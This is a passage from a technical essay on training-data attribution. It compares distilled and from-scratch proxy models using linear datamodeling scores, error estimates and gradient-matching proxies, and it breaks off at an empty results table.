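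*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) argues that experiments on proxies alone can never establish whether their results hold at a larger scale. That requires additional experiments on larger models, which an outsider can't run on a closed target. The paper also warns that a proxy can't be used to study an ability that appears only above a certain model size. The HellaSwag result weakens this warning, since a model's loss may be informative long before its accuracy rises, but it doesn't help with behaviours for which nobody has found a similarly smooth measure.

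### Many small released models are already distilled

Khaddaj and colleagues trained their language-model proxies themselves. An investigator with less compute would usually fine-tune a small downloaded model, but that model may already have learned from a larger one. Anshumann and colleagues note that researchers have often used distillation to improve small language models and many also use larger models to write or filter training text.

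DistilGPT2 is one example, and *Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report on Google's open models, describes another. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models on a larger model's probabilities for each next token, minimising the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution and the student's. This loss equals the forward KL divergence plus a term the student can't change. In the earlier notation, it has $\alpha=1$ and a temperature of 1, with no weight on the actual next token.

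A downloaded proxy may already have been distilled from another model, and how much this matters depends on that teacher. If the teacher is unrelated to the target, the proxy still contains no signal from the target, although distillation may have changed what it memorised in pretraining. If the developer fine-tuned the target from the teacher, the proxy has already imitated a close relative of the target, as Zhang and colleagues' DistilGPT2 proxy has. Comparing that proxy with and without further distillation measures only what the extra imitation adds, and could understate the benefit of distillation as a whole.

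The image proxies started from random weights, so they allow a cleaner comparison. A similar comparison for language models would require a small model that had ordinary pretraining on text no larger model wrote or selected. An investigator would have to find one whose developer documents this, or pretrain one.

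## Distillation and training from scratch compared on the same proxies

Zhang and colleagues trained each proxy twice, once from scratch and once by distillation, and compared the LDS of the two versions. Distillation raised LDS by an average of 0.003 across the 15 proxies that ran. Architecture mattered far more, with differences of up to 0.27 between proxies for the same target.

### The experiment

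The image target is a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 small photographs to distinguish cats from dogs. The music target is a six-layer Music Transformer trained on 5,000 examples from MAESTRO, a collection of piano performances. For text, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,656 passages from WikiText-2. They tested the attributions on 500 pictures, 178 pieces of music and 481 passages.

The image and music proxies started from random weights. The text proxies started from public pretrained checkpoints whether or not they were distilled, although the results caption mentions random initialization. The distilled versions used the settings given earlier ($\alpha$ of 0.99 for images and 0.9 for music and text, temperature 2).

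Both versions then went through the same TRAK procedure, which shrank each gradient to 512 numbers for images and music and to 2,048 for text. The researchers tested the scores with 50 models that had the target's configuration, each trained on a random half of the data. The models came from *dattri* (2024), an open library of attribution methods, so all proxies for a given target were tested with the same ones.

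| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS, from scratch | LDS, distilled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.0994 | 0.1050 | +0.0056 |
| | ResNet-9-Deep | 2.28 | 0.2773 | 0.2695 | −0.0078 |
| | ResNet-9-Wide | 1.57 | 0.3242 | 0.3338 | +0.0096 |
| | ResNet-9 (same design) | 1.00 | 0.3235 | 0.3316 | +0.0081 |
| | ResNet-9-Small | 0.25 | 0.2835 | 0.3124 | +0.0289 |
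| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.2118 | 0.2077 | −0.0041 |
| | Plain convolutional network (CNN) | 0.055 | 0.1367 | 0.1181 | −0.0186 |
| | Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | 0.041 | 0.0515 | 0.0661 | +0.0146 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.0541 | 0.0541 | 0 |
| Music Transformer | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.2872 | 0.2996 | +0.0124 |
| | 6 layers (same design) | 1.00 | 0.4578 | 0.4557 | −0.0021 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.4480 | 0.4540 | +0.0060 |
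| GPT-2 | GPT-2 (same design) | 1.00 | 0.1689 | 0.1668 | −0.0021 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.1645 | 0.1676 | +0.0031 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.1039 | 0.1003 | −0.0036 |

A sixteenth proxy, GPT-2 Medium, ran out of GPU memory.

Distillation raised the LDS of eight proxies, lowered that of six and left one unchanged. ResNet-9-Small had the largest gain and the plain CNN had the largest loss. Excluding ResNet-9-Small lowers the average gain from 0.0033 to 0.0015. If the 15 changes are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average change is about −0.003 to +0.009, so the data are consistent with a small gain, no effect or a very small loss.

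Distillation and training from scratch tied for logistic regression, where distillation can change only part of the proxy's scores. With two classes, TRAK's output function for this model is the difference between two weighted sums of the pixels, so its gradient with respect to the weights is the pixel values, with signs that depend on the label. This gradient does not depend on the learned weights, so distillation can change only the residuals, $1-p$. The residuals presumably did change, since the two versions minimised different losses, but the LDS stayed the same to four decimal places.

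### Similar designs and similar sizes

ResNet-9-Deep and ResNet-18 both have about 11 million parameters, but when trained from scratch they scored 0.2773 and 0.0994, respectively. That gap is six times the largest gain from distillation. ResNet-9-Deep keeps the target's layout and doubles the number of blocks in each stage, whereas ResNet-18 has a different layout, with four stages of two blocks each.

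Small size lowered a proxy's score less than a different architecture did. TinyResNet has 1.5 percent of the target's parameters and still reached 0.2118, about two-thirds of the score of a proxy with the target's design. The plain CNN and the MLP both scored much lower, although the CNN has nearly four times as many parameters as TinyResNet and the MLP nearly three times as many.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should come from the target's architecture family, and that guessing the other settings at random does little harm. Their results support the first claim better than the second. ResNet-18 is a very common ResNet, so someone who knew only that the target was a ResNet might well have picked it. But it scored lower than the plain CNN, which has no residual connections (shortcuts between layers). The nine-layer Music Transformer differs from its target only in having three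 extra layers, yet it lost more than a third of the LDS.

Making a proxy too deep seems to lower the LDS more than making it too shallow or too wide. Halving the depth of the Music Transformer lowered the LDS by only 2 percent, and widening the ResNet-9 did not lower it at all. This may partly explain why Khaddaj and colleagues found such small losses, since their image proxies differed from the target only in width. An investigator who is unsure of a target's depth might do better to guess too low than too high, though the evidence comes from very few models.

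Another possible explanation for the deeper proxies' poor scores is that they were badly trained. All the image proxies had 20 passes over the data. For the music models, the appendix gives three passes in one place and ten in another. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well each proxy performed its task, and a deep network that had barely learned its task could give poor attributions even if its architecture were suitable.

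TinyStories-GPT2-3M, the smallest text proxy, has 3 percent of GPT-2's parameters and scored 0.1039, compared with 0.1689 for GPT-2. But its developer pretrained it on simple stories instead of general web text, so again either the size or the pretraining data could explain the lower score.

### Can distillation rescue a poor match?

An outsider who can query the target but doesn't know its architecture has to guess it, and would need distillation to make up for a wrong guess. One way to check whether it does is to compare each proxy trained from scratch with a from-scratch proxy that has the target's architecture, then see how much of the gap between them distillation closed.

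| Proxy | Gap before distillation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.004 | 70% |
| Music Transformer, 3 layers | 0.010 | 61% |
| ResNet-9-Small | 0.040 | 72% |
| Music Transformer, 9 layers | 0.171 | 7% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.224 | 2% |
| MLP | 0.272 | 5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.269 | 0% |
| Plain CNN | 0.187 | −10% |

For the four image proxies with a different layout (ResNet-18, the CNN, the MLP and logistic regression), the average change was +0.0004. Distillation did not make any of them a good proxy. This fits the earlier argument that matching outputs corrects a proxy's residuals but not necessarily its kernel. Distillation could not help logistic regression because its kernel depends only on the pixels.

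The top three rows are more encouraging. These proxies share the target's general design and have between a quarter and two-thirds of its parameters, as an investigator would normally want. All three improved, by 0.013 on average. It would make sense for moderately smaller proxies of the right design to benefit, since their kernels may already be close and their confidences slightly off. However, most of the average gain comes from ResNet-9-Small, and patterns like this are easy to find after the fact in 15 numbers. TinyResNet and TinyStories-GPT2-3M, which are much smaller, both got slightly worse.

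The evidence on mismatched architectures also comes from a single task. All the music and text proxies were Transformers like their targets, so the experiment did not test whether distillation could help a proxy with a different architecture imitate a language model.

### How precise the scores are

The published results have no error bars, but we can estimate them roughly. When the true correlation is weak, a rank correlation over 50 subsets has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{49}=0.14$ for a single test image. Averaging over 500 test images reduces this to about 0.006 if the errors are independent. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of about 0.009, so differences of up to 0.018, or two standard errors, could easily be noise.

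Among the image results, only the gain for ResNet-9-Small and the loss for the plain CNN exceed that limit. For music, with 178 test pieces, the limit is about 0.03, and all three changes are much smaller.

The true limits could be narrower, because both versions of a proxy were scored against the same retrained models, so part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. They could also be wider, because the test examples share those models, so their errors are not fully independent, and because each version depends on its own set of five or ten randomly seeded proxies. The two scores that Zhang and colleagues report for the fine-tuned GPT-2 differ by 0.0076, which is twice the largest change from distillation in the text experiment.

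Better error bars would need no further training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) computes 95 percent intervals for the LDS by repeatedly resampling the subsets. Applying the same procedure to the difference between the two versions of each proxy would show which changes are larger than the error from the choice of subsets. Repeating the comparison with new proxy seeds would account for the remaining variation, but would require training more proxies.

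Random variation in the retrained models also makes every LDS too low. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this effect. Let $\lambda$ be the variance in a model's output due to the random seed, divided by the variance due to the choice of training subset, and let $R$ be the number of models trained on each subset. Then

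$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The formula is for Pearson correlation, but rank correlation behaves almost the same way at the low values found here. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Zhang and colleagues had one model per subset, so $R=1$. If the CIFAR-10 estimate also holds for the cats-and-dogs task, the measured scores are a little under half of what they would be without this noise. For text, the measured scores would be about 85 percent of their noise-free values.

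The average gain of 0.004 on the image task could therefore correspond to a true gain of about 0.008. But the noise shrinks the scores of both versions and the gaps between architectures by the same factor, so distillation's effect looks smaller in absolute terms but not relative to the effect of architecture.

Using only 50 subsets introduces a much smaller bias. Vary and colleagues give the expected value of the sample correlation as $\frac{(m-2)\rho+3\tau}{m+1}$, where $m$ is the number of subsets, $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation. Kendall's correlation counts how many pairs of subsets are in the right order. For weak correlations in roughly normal data, $\tau$ is about two-thirds of $\rho$, so at $m=50$ the measured LDS is about 2 percent too low on average. This hardly affects the comparison.

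### Which design choices could hide a benefit

Zhang and colleagues kept only the distilled proxies whose outputs on test data were closer to the target's than those of the version trained from scratch. If this selection affected the results, it favoured distillation by removing the cases where imitation failed, so it cannot explain the lack of improvement. But they do not report how much closer the outputs became. If most were only slightly closer, the experiment provides little evidence of what a much more faithful student could achieve.

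The choice of image task is a stronger objection, since nine of the 15 comparisons use it. The task has only two classes, cats and dogs, so each image has one wrong answer, and distillation can't correct how a proxy divides probability among wrong answers. With ten or a hundred classes, the target's outputs would contain more information for the proxy to learn from, and distillation might show a gain that it could not show here.

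In the text experiment, fine-tuning seems to add little, since the public GPT-2 checkpoint gave attributions at least as good before fine-tuning as after. If so, whether the proxy learns from the text or from the target during those three passes probably doesn't matter much. Both versions of DistilGPT2 also start from an already distilled model. The three text comparisons are therefore weak evidence against distillation.

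The experiment also used only TRAK, in a configuration that needs fairly little compute. Vary and colleagues evaluated EK-FAC, an influence function with a structured approximation of the Hessian, on the same number of WikiText-2 training passages and test documents. With ten fine-tuned GPT-2 models and five retrained models per subset, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.464, nearly three times the TRAK score for GPT-2 in the proxy experiment. The extra retraining explains little of this difference. A more accurate method might reveal differences between distilled and from-scratch proxies that TRAK's errors obscure.

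TRAK's random projection could have a similar effect. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues projected each gradient to 20,480 numbers, 40 times as many as in the proxy experiment. The proxy experiment's smaller projection may be enough for a dataset of 5,000 pictures, but it discards more detail, including any detail that distillation had improved.

The experiment used only one setting of $\alpha$ and temperature for each target, so it cannot show whether a more even mixture would help. Such a mixture might have kept the proxy closer to a minimum of the label loss, whose gradients TRAK uses, while still teaching it something about the target.

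The teacher may also have leaked information about the half of the data that each proxy was not trained on, which could have improved or worsened the scores. Because the retrained models in the test learned from labels, the LDS could fail to measure a benefit that applies only to the one trained target.

Given these objections, distillation may still have a modest benefit, especially for smaller proxies that share the target's design and for tasks with many classes. The objections give much less reason to think it can make up for a mismatched design in the image proxies. Distillation lowered the plain CNN's score by 0.019, when it would have had to raise it by 0.187 to match a proxy of the target's own design.

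### Later comparisons

No one appears to have published a replication of this paired experiment. Paulo et al. and Luo et al. tested influence across different language models, but they compared separately trained models and did not distil one from another.

The closest later evidence comes from Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*. They compressed the target's weights into a smaller proxy, then trained the proxy to match the target's gradients and outputs together. To judge a proxy, they used it to select the best 5 percent of the training examples, fine-tuned the target on the selection, and measured the target's accuracy on three benchmarks.

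With Llama 3.2 3B as the target, training without the output-matching term lowered a proxy's average accuracy by 0.2 points at 2.5 billion parameters and 0.3 points at 1.8 billion. At 1.3 billion, the smallest size, the drop was 0.7 or 0.9 points, depending on which of two reported results for the full method is used. Output matching therefore seemed to help most when the proxy was much smaller than the target.

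But these differences are close to the noise. For the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, Chen and colleagues also varied the weight on output matching:

| Weight on output matching | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46.90 |
| 0.1 | 47.54 |
| 0.01 | 46.59 |
| 0.001 | 46.36 |
| None | 46.85 |

A weight of 0.001 should be almost the same as no output matching, yet the two results differ by half a point, only slightly less than the gain at the best weight. The comparison also has no proxy trained to match outputs alone, so it shows at most that output matching is a useful addition to gradient matching. Accuracy after data selection also measures something different from the LDS, since a proxy can pick good training data without ranking examples as the target would.

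Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, found a weak link between output agreement and attribution quality in a different task. They used small open models as proxies to find the earlier steps in an AI agent's history that led to a given action, such as the message that supplied a reservation number. Some proxies ranked the correct step higher than the agent's own model did, even though they matched its actions less often. But the correct steps came from annotations of the visible history, so a proxy could do well by picking out relevant text without resembling the agent's model.

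## Whether the score describes one trained model or its training recipe

Distillation barely changed the LDS of Zhang and colleagues' proxies, but the LDS may not measure what distillation adds. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer wrong tax advice, and an investigator suspects a document in its training data. The investigator might want to know whether a new model, trained the same way but without the document, would typically give the same advice. That is a question about the *recipe*, meaning the data, the design and the training settings. Or they might want to know whether the document made this particular model give the advice, which is a question about the *checkpoint*, the set of weights that a single run of the recipe produced.

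A document's score for one trained model can differ from its score for the training recipe because training is random. Two runs on the same data usually start from different weights and process the examples in a different order, so a document can matter in one run and hardly at all in another. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) repeatedly trained a small image classifier with and without individual images from a set of 500, to test whether each image's effect on each test image stood out from the variation between runs. Most effects did not, with an average p-value of 0.69 when the starting weights varied and 0.49 when only the order of the data did. A few pairs of training and test images did show a consistent effect.

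### Why the LDS measures the recipe

Let $F(S)$ be the average output, over many runs, of models trained on a subset $S$. A single run with random seed $\xi$ deviates from that average by some amount $\varepsilon$, so Vary and colleagues write its output as

$$f(S,\xi)=F(S)+\varepsilon(S,\xi)$$

The target is one run on the full dataset $D$ with some seed $\xi_0$, and its output is $F(D)+\varepsilon(D,\xi_0)$.

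The models retrained for the LDS have new seeds, so the ground truth does not depend on $\xi_0$. The deviations of their outputs from $F$ average to zero and are independent of $g(S)$, the prediction from the proxy's scores, so the covariance of $g$ with the outputs equals its covariance with $F$. If the developer replaced the target with another run of the same recipe, the ground truth would not change.

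A proxy trained from scratch with the target's design is roughly another run of the same recipe, with its own deviation. Distillation moves the proxy's outputs towards the target's, $F(D)+\varepsilon(D,\xi_0)$, so the new information the proxy gets is mainly the target's deviation, which the LDS does not measure.

Predicting the target's own run perfectly could even lower the score. Suppose $g(S)$ equals $f(S,\xi_0)$, the output the target's own run would have given on each subset. Let $\lambda$ again be the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the subset. If deviations under different seeds are independent, the correlation of $g$ with one new run per subset is $1/(1+\lambda)$, compared with $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$ for a perfect prediction of $F$. Vary and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ at 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, which gives correlations of 0.72 and 0.85.

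Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the LDS, and note that methods such as TracIn were designed to explain a single training run. Their finding of no improvement therefore doesn't show that distillation transferred nothing useful. But the limitation matters less for proxies whose architecture differs from the target's. A plain CNN is not a run of a ResNet recipe, so the target's outputs could give it information about $F$ as well as about $\varepsilon$. The LDS would detect a better approximation of $F$, and the mismatched image proxies showed no improvement on average.

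### Who needs which answer

The flat result still applies for anyone interested in the recipe. A developer choosing data for the next model will train it with a new seed, so the current checkpoint's peculiarities don't matter. In a poster about attribution under random training, Mlodozeniec and Reid report that influence functions worked better for choosing which data to drop for vision transformers when they accounted for this randomness than when the seed was held fixed.

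Someone investigating the output of a deployed model has more reason to care about the checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues argue that paying data contributors also requires scores for a specific model. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object to retraining-based scores because they are the same for every model a recipe produces.

Such scores average out the effects of data order. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that influence functions give two copies of a text the same score even if the model was trained on one early and the other late. In the paper's run of a 410-million-parameter language model, examples had the most influence in a very short opening phase and towards the end. If the order is random, averaging over many runs removes this difference, even though it existed in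 the run that produced the target. An outsider can't reconstruct that run, and their only evidence about it is the target's outputs, which a proxy trained from scratch doesn't use.

A developer can measure checkpoint-level influence directly by repeating the run with the same seed. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiated through the entire training run to find how the final loss depends on each example's weight. They removed random 1 percent subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained a ResNet-9 with everything else fixed, and compared the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. Removing more data lowers the correlation because the prediction is linear. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open attribution library, reports similar accuracy for the method on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. For each test example, the calculation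 takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

### Treating the trained model as a random draw

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, develop the recipe-level view further. They regard training as drawing one model from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and they define an example's influence as the change in the distribution of outputs when the developer removes it:

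$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(\mu_D\,\|\,\mu_{D\setminus z}\big)$$

Here $\mu_D$ is the distribution of the output over runs on $D$, and $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. If $\Delta$ is the difference in means, the result is the influence that the LDS tests. Other choices of $\Delta$ can pick out different examples as influential. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose versions of the LDS that use other measures of difference.

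They also prove, under certain assumptions about convergence, that an influence function computed on a trained model approximates how that model's weights would shift if a training example were removed, apart from movements in directions where the loss is flat. Shifting many independently trained models in this way gives approximate samples of the models the recipe would produce without the example. A score from one model therefore describes a single draw from the recipe, while a score averaged over independently trained models, as in TRAK, describes the recipe itself.

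There is a reason to prefer training from scratch for some questions, such as which training examples make the recipe's results unpredictable. Proxies trained from scratch with different seeds vary roughly as independent runs of the recipe do. Those distilled from a single target all imitate the result of one run, so they probably vary too little to identify these examples.

### A response function that resembles distillation

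Influence functions often predict retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that they accurately estimate something else, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function*. It starts from the current weights $\theta^s$ and finds the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

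The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the $N$ training examples. The second pushes up the loss on the example $z$, with $\epsilon=1/N$ for a full removal. The third keeps the weights close to where they were. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a linear approximation made at the old one:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\mathcal{L}(y,t_i)-\mathcal{L}(y^s,t_i)-\nabla_y\mathcal{L}(y^s,t_i)^\top(y-y^s)$$

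where $\mathcal{L}(y,t_i)$ is the loss of output $y$ on label $t_i$. For cross-entropy the label cancels, leaving $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^s}\,\|\,p_\theta)$. This is the distillation loss with $\alpha=1$ and $T=1$, with the current model as the teacher.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of each of five networks trained on handwritten digits. The influence estimates had a rank correlation between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the response function. Some later work, such as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), uses the response function instead of retraining as the standard for judging influence estimates.

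Only the first term of the response function resembles distillation. Its "student" starts as the target itself, so it has the target's kernel, and the first term keeps it close to the target while the second perturbs it. A proxy starts as a different model with its own kernel, and the distillation loss must move it towards the target.

The earlier three-point example illustrates this with a target A stopped at a slope of 2 and a proxy B that also has an intercept. The table gives the change in each prediction at $x=1$, calculated from the response function with $\beta=0$.

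| Removed example | Target A | B distilled from A | B trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,0)$ | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| $(0,-2)$ | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| $(1,2)$ | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The distilled proxy is much closer to the target. Its zero for $(1,2)$, which looked like an error earlier, is correct for this target. The remaining error, for $(0,-2)$, comes from B's intercept, and distillation can't remove it. Distillation can therefore help describe a checkpoint in principle, although one toy example is little evidence of how much it helps in neural networks.

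The response function also weakens the earlier objection that a distilled student is at the wrong minimum, because it only needs the current outputs as its reference and does not need the label loss to be at a minimum.

The score describes how the finished model would react to further training on an example, not how that example contributed to the original training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* and call the reaction *sensitivity*. They propose measuring it by training the finished model further, once with the example and once without it, and averaging the difference over several data orders. Simple gradient products matched this measure well at first, but less well as the extra training went on. Influence functions were more stable, but never matched it as closely as gradient products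 did at their best.

### Other tests for a distilled proxy

The most direct way to check whether distillation brought the proxy's scores closer to those of the target checkpoint is to run the same attribution method on both models and correlate the scores. This requires access to the target's weights but no retraining on subsets. Because two runs of the same recipe already agree to some extent, the check also needs a control comparison between the proxy and a second model trained with the target's recipe. If distillation transferred something specific to the target, the proxy's scores will correlate better with the target's than with the second model's.

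Part of that agreement could come from the residuals alone. Using the target's residuals in every set of scores would isolate the kernel's contribution. Even then, high agreement would not prove the scores correct, because the attribution method could make the same errors on the proxy and the target.

Removal tests check the scores against actual retraining. In the *brittleness* test, the investigator removes the highest-scoring examples and counts how many must be removed before a retrained model changes its prediction. The test depends only on the top of the ranking, which suits an investigator looking for the few examples behind an error. It could expose a distilled proxy that misses an unusual example the target had memorised. But if retraining uses new seeds, the test measures the recipe, as the LDS does. Keeping the target's seed would make it a checkpoint-level test. A borderline prediction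 may also flip even when no examples are removed, so the investigator should retrain on the full data as well.

Testing whether a proxy can detect mislabelled examples takes less compute, but could make a distilled proxy look better than it is. Suppose someone labels a cat photograph "dog" and the target, which hasn't memorised the error, gives "dog" a probability of 0.1. A faithful student does the same, so its residual is 0.9 and the photograph stands out. The investigator could have found the error from the target's outputs without any proxy. If the target has memorised the wrong label, the student may copy that too, making the error harder to spot. The result depends heavily on what the target memorised and is weak evidence of which examples influenced a given output. Park and colleagues warn more generally that such tests may depend too much on the details of the task.

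### An experiment that would separate the two questions

A developer or academic group could test both levels using a ResNet-9 trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 as the target. They would record its seed and train a sibling model with the same recipe but a different seed. They would then build three groups of smaller ResNet proxies, one trained from scratch, one distilled from the target and one distilled from the sibling.

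The recipe-level test could use outputs that Vary and colleagues have already published, from ResNet-9 models trained on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each. The checkpoint-level test would require retraining the target with its original seed on 100 versions of the dataset, each missing a random 1 percent. This would take 25 hours on one graphics processor at 15 minutes per run, which is a generous estimate for this network.

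The two tests require removing different amounts of data. If the effects of examples add up, removing 1 percent of the data produces about a 25th of the variance that removing a random half does. The seed noise on CIFAR-10 would be nearly 90 times as large as the signal, and even 40 new seeds per subset would leave a lot of noise. A fixed seed avoids this problem only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and Ilyas and Engstrom warn that many standard training routines do not. Computing MAGIC scores on the target would show how predictable the fixed-seed outputs are.

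If distillation transfers knowledge of the checkpoint, the proxies distilled from the target should beat both the sibling's students and the from-scratch proxies on the fixed-seed test, but have no advantage over the sibling's students on the recipe-level test. If both distilled groups beat the from-scratch group by the same amount, learning from a teacher's probabilities helps, but it doesn't matter which run produced the teacher. If all three groups tie on the fixed-seed test while MAGIC predicts the outputs well, distillation has failed to transfer the target's influences, and the blind spot of the LDS can't explain the tie.

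## Distilling gradients or influence scores as well as outputs

Training a proxy to match the target's outputs only partly constrains the proxy's gradients, so training it to match the target's gradients too might improve its attributions. Chen and colleagues do this with IProX, the method behind the compressed proxies described earlier. Both the compression and the training that follows need the target's weights, so people without access to them can't use it. It suits a developer who wants to fine-tune a large model on the most useful part of a dataset but doesn't have enough compute to calculate that model's gradients for every candidate example.

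### Compressing the weights

Take one layer of the target, with weight matrix $W$. Let $h$ be the layer's input on some example, and let $\delta$ be the *upstream gradient*, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is then $\delta h^\top$. TracIn sums inner products of such gradients, and for one layer and one checkpoint the inner product splits into two factors:

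$$I(z,z')=\big(\delta(z)\cdot\delta(z')\big)\,\big(h(z)\cdot h(z')\big)$$

Engineers often shrink a weight matrix $W$ with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size. Keeping only the $r$ largest gives an approximation $\hat W=AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is $m$ by $n$, this replaces $mn$ numbers with $r(m+n)$. Plain SVD minimizes the squared error in the weights, but it counts errors in all weights equally, even though some weights affect the model much more than others.

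Chen and colleagues instead weight each error by its effect on the loss. If compression changes $W$ by $E$, the loss on example $z$ changes by about $e(z)=\delta(z)^\top E\,h(z)$. They look for the compressed matrix with the smallest average of $e(z)^2$. If the inputs and upstream gradients are independent, this amounts to

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \big\|C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W-\hat W)\,C_h^{1/2}\big\|_F^2$$

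where $C_h$ is the average of $hh^\top$, $C_\delta$ is the average of $\delta\delta^\top$, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries. To solve it, they multiply $W$ by the two square roots, apply an ordinary SVD, keep the top $r$ pieces and undo the multiplication. A few hundred to two thousand samples of inputs and gradients are enough to estimate the two averages.

Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, and we can keep only one of them. Plain SVD keeps the 3. But if the second input is typically three times as large as the first, and the two upstream gradients are the same size, dropping the 2 gives an average $e^2$ of $2^2\times 9=36$ and dropping the 3 gives $3^2\times 1=9$, so the reweighted SVD keeps the 2.

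Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how far compressing one layer can change that layer's part of the influence scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|I_{\hat W}(z,z')-I_W(z,z')\big|\ \le\ C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,[e(z)^2]}$$

The proof assumes that the upstream gradients change smoothly with the layer's output, that inputs and gradients have finite average squared size, and that the compression error is not much larger on validation examples than on training examples.

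The bound also assumes that the change compression makes to a layer's output, $Eh$, is never close to perpendicular to the upstream gradient $\delta$. This assumption is harder to accept, because two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The objective even encourages this, since making $Eh$ perpendicular to $\delta$ is one way to make $\delta^\top Eh$ small. The constant $C$ grows without limit as the two approach a right angle, so the bound may be too loose to be informative about a real network. It gives a rationale for the objective, but evidence that the objective works has to come from experiments.

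The best compression also depends on the attribution method. For influence functions, Chen and colleagues derive an objective with $C_\delta^{-1/2}$ and $C_h^{-1/2}$ in place of the square roots, so it penalises errors most in directions where inputs and gradients are small. The inverse Hessian magnifies those directions. A proxy compressed for TracIn could therefore lose details that matter for influence functions.

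### Matching the gradients

Errors from many compressed layers build up, so IProX then trains the proxy to correct them. The target's gradient for a layer is an $m$ by $n$ matrix $G$, while the proxy has separate gradients for $A$ and $B$. Expanding the proxy's gradients to full size would make every later influence calculation expensive. Chen and colleagues shrink the target's gradient instead. By the chain rule, a layer with weights $AB$ and gradient $G$ has the gradient $GB^\top$ with respect to $A$ and $A^\top G$ with respect to $B$. The training loss is

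$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{layers}}\Big[d\big(\nabla_A,\,GB^\top\big)+d\big(\nabla_B,\,A^\top G\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of compressed layers, $\nabla_A$ and $\nabla_B$ are the proxy's own gradients, and $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of its two arguments. The last term is the usual distillation loss with forward KL, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Chen and colleagues include it to keep the proxy's behaviour close to the target's while the proxy's gradients change.

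This loss only partly constrains the kernel part of an attribution score, which output matching does not constrain. Each gradient in the loss is averaged over a batch of four examples, whereas attribution needs a separate gradient for each example. Even a perfect match would not reproduce the target's TracIn scores. For two examples with target gradients $G$ and $G'$, the proxy's inner product would be $\langle GB^\top,G'B^\top\rangle+\langle A^\top G,A^\top G'\rangle$, which differs from $\langle G,G'\rangle$ because it gives more weight to the directions in which $A$ and $B$ are large and none to those that compression removed.

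### Does compression keep the ranking of examples?

Chen and colleagues tested this on a small four-layer network with an artificial classification task. They compressed the network by different amounts and compared its loss and its TracIn ranking of the examples with those of the original. With plain SVD, mild compression hardly changed the loss, but the rank correlation with the original scores fell much faster. The reweighted SVD preserved the loss about as well and the ranking much better.

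This test clearly shows that a proxy can perform like the target and still rank the training examples differently. It is also the only test in the paper that compares a proxy's influence scores with the target's, as Chen and colleagues measured something else for language models.

### Accuracy after data selection

They used each proxy to pick the best 5 percent of Dolly, a collection of instructions and responses, then fine-tuned the target on that selection. The table shows the target's average score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), BBH (reasoning problems) and TyDiQA (questions in nine languages). A "released proxy" is a smaller model from the same family that anyone can download and that may itself have learned from a larger model.

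| Target | Selected by the target | Released proxy | Small IProX proxy | Large IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
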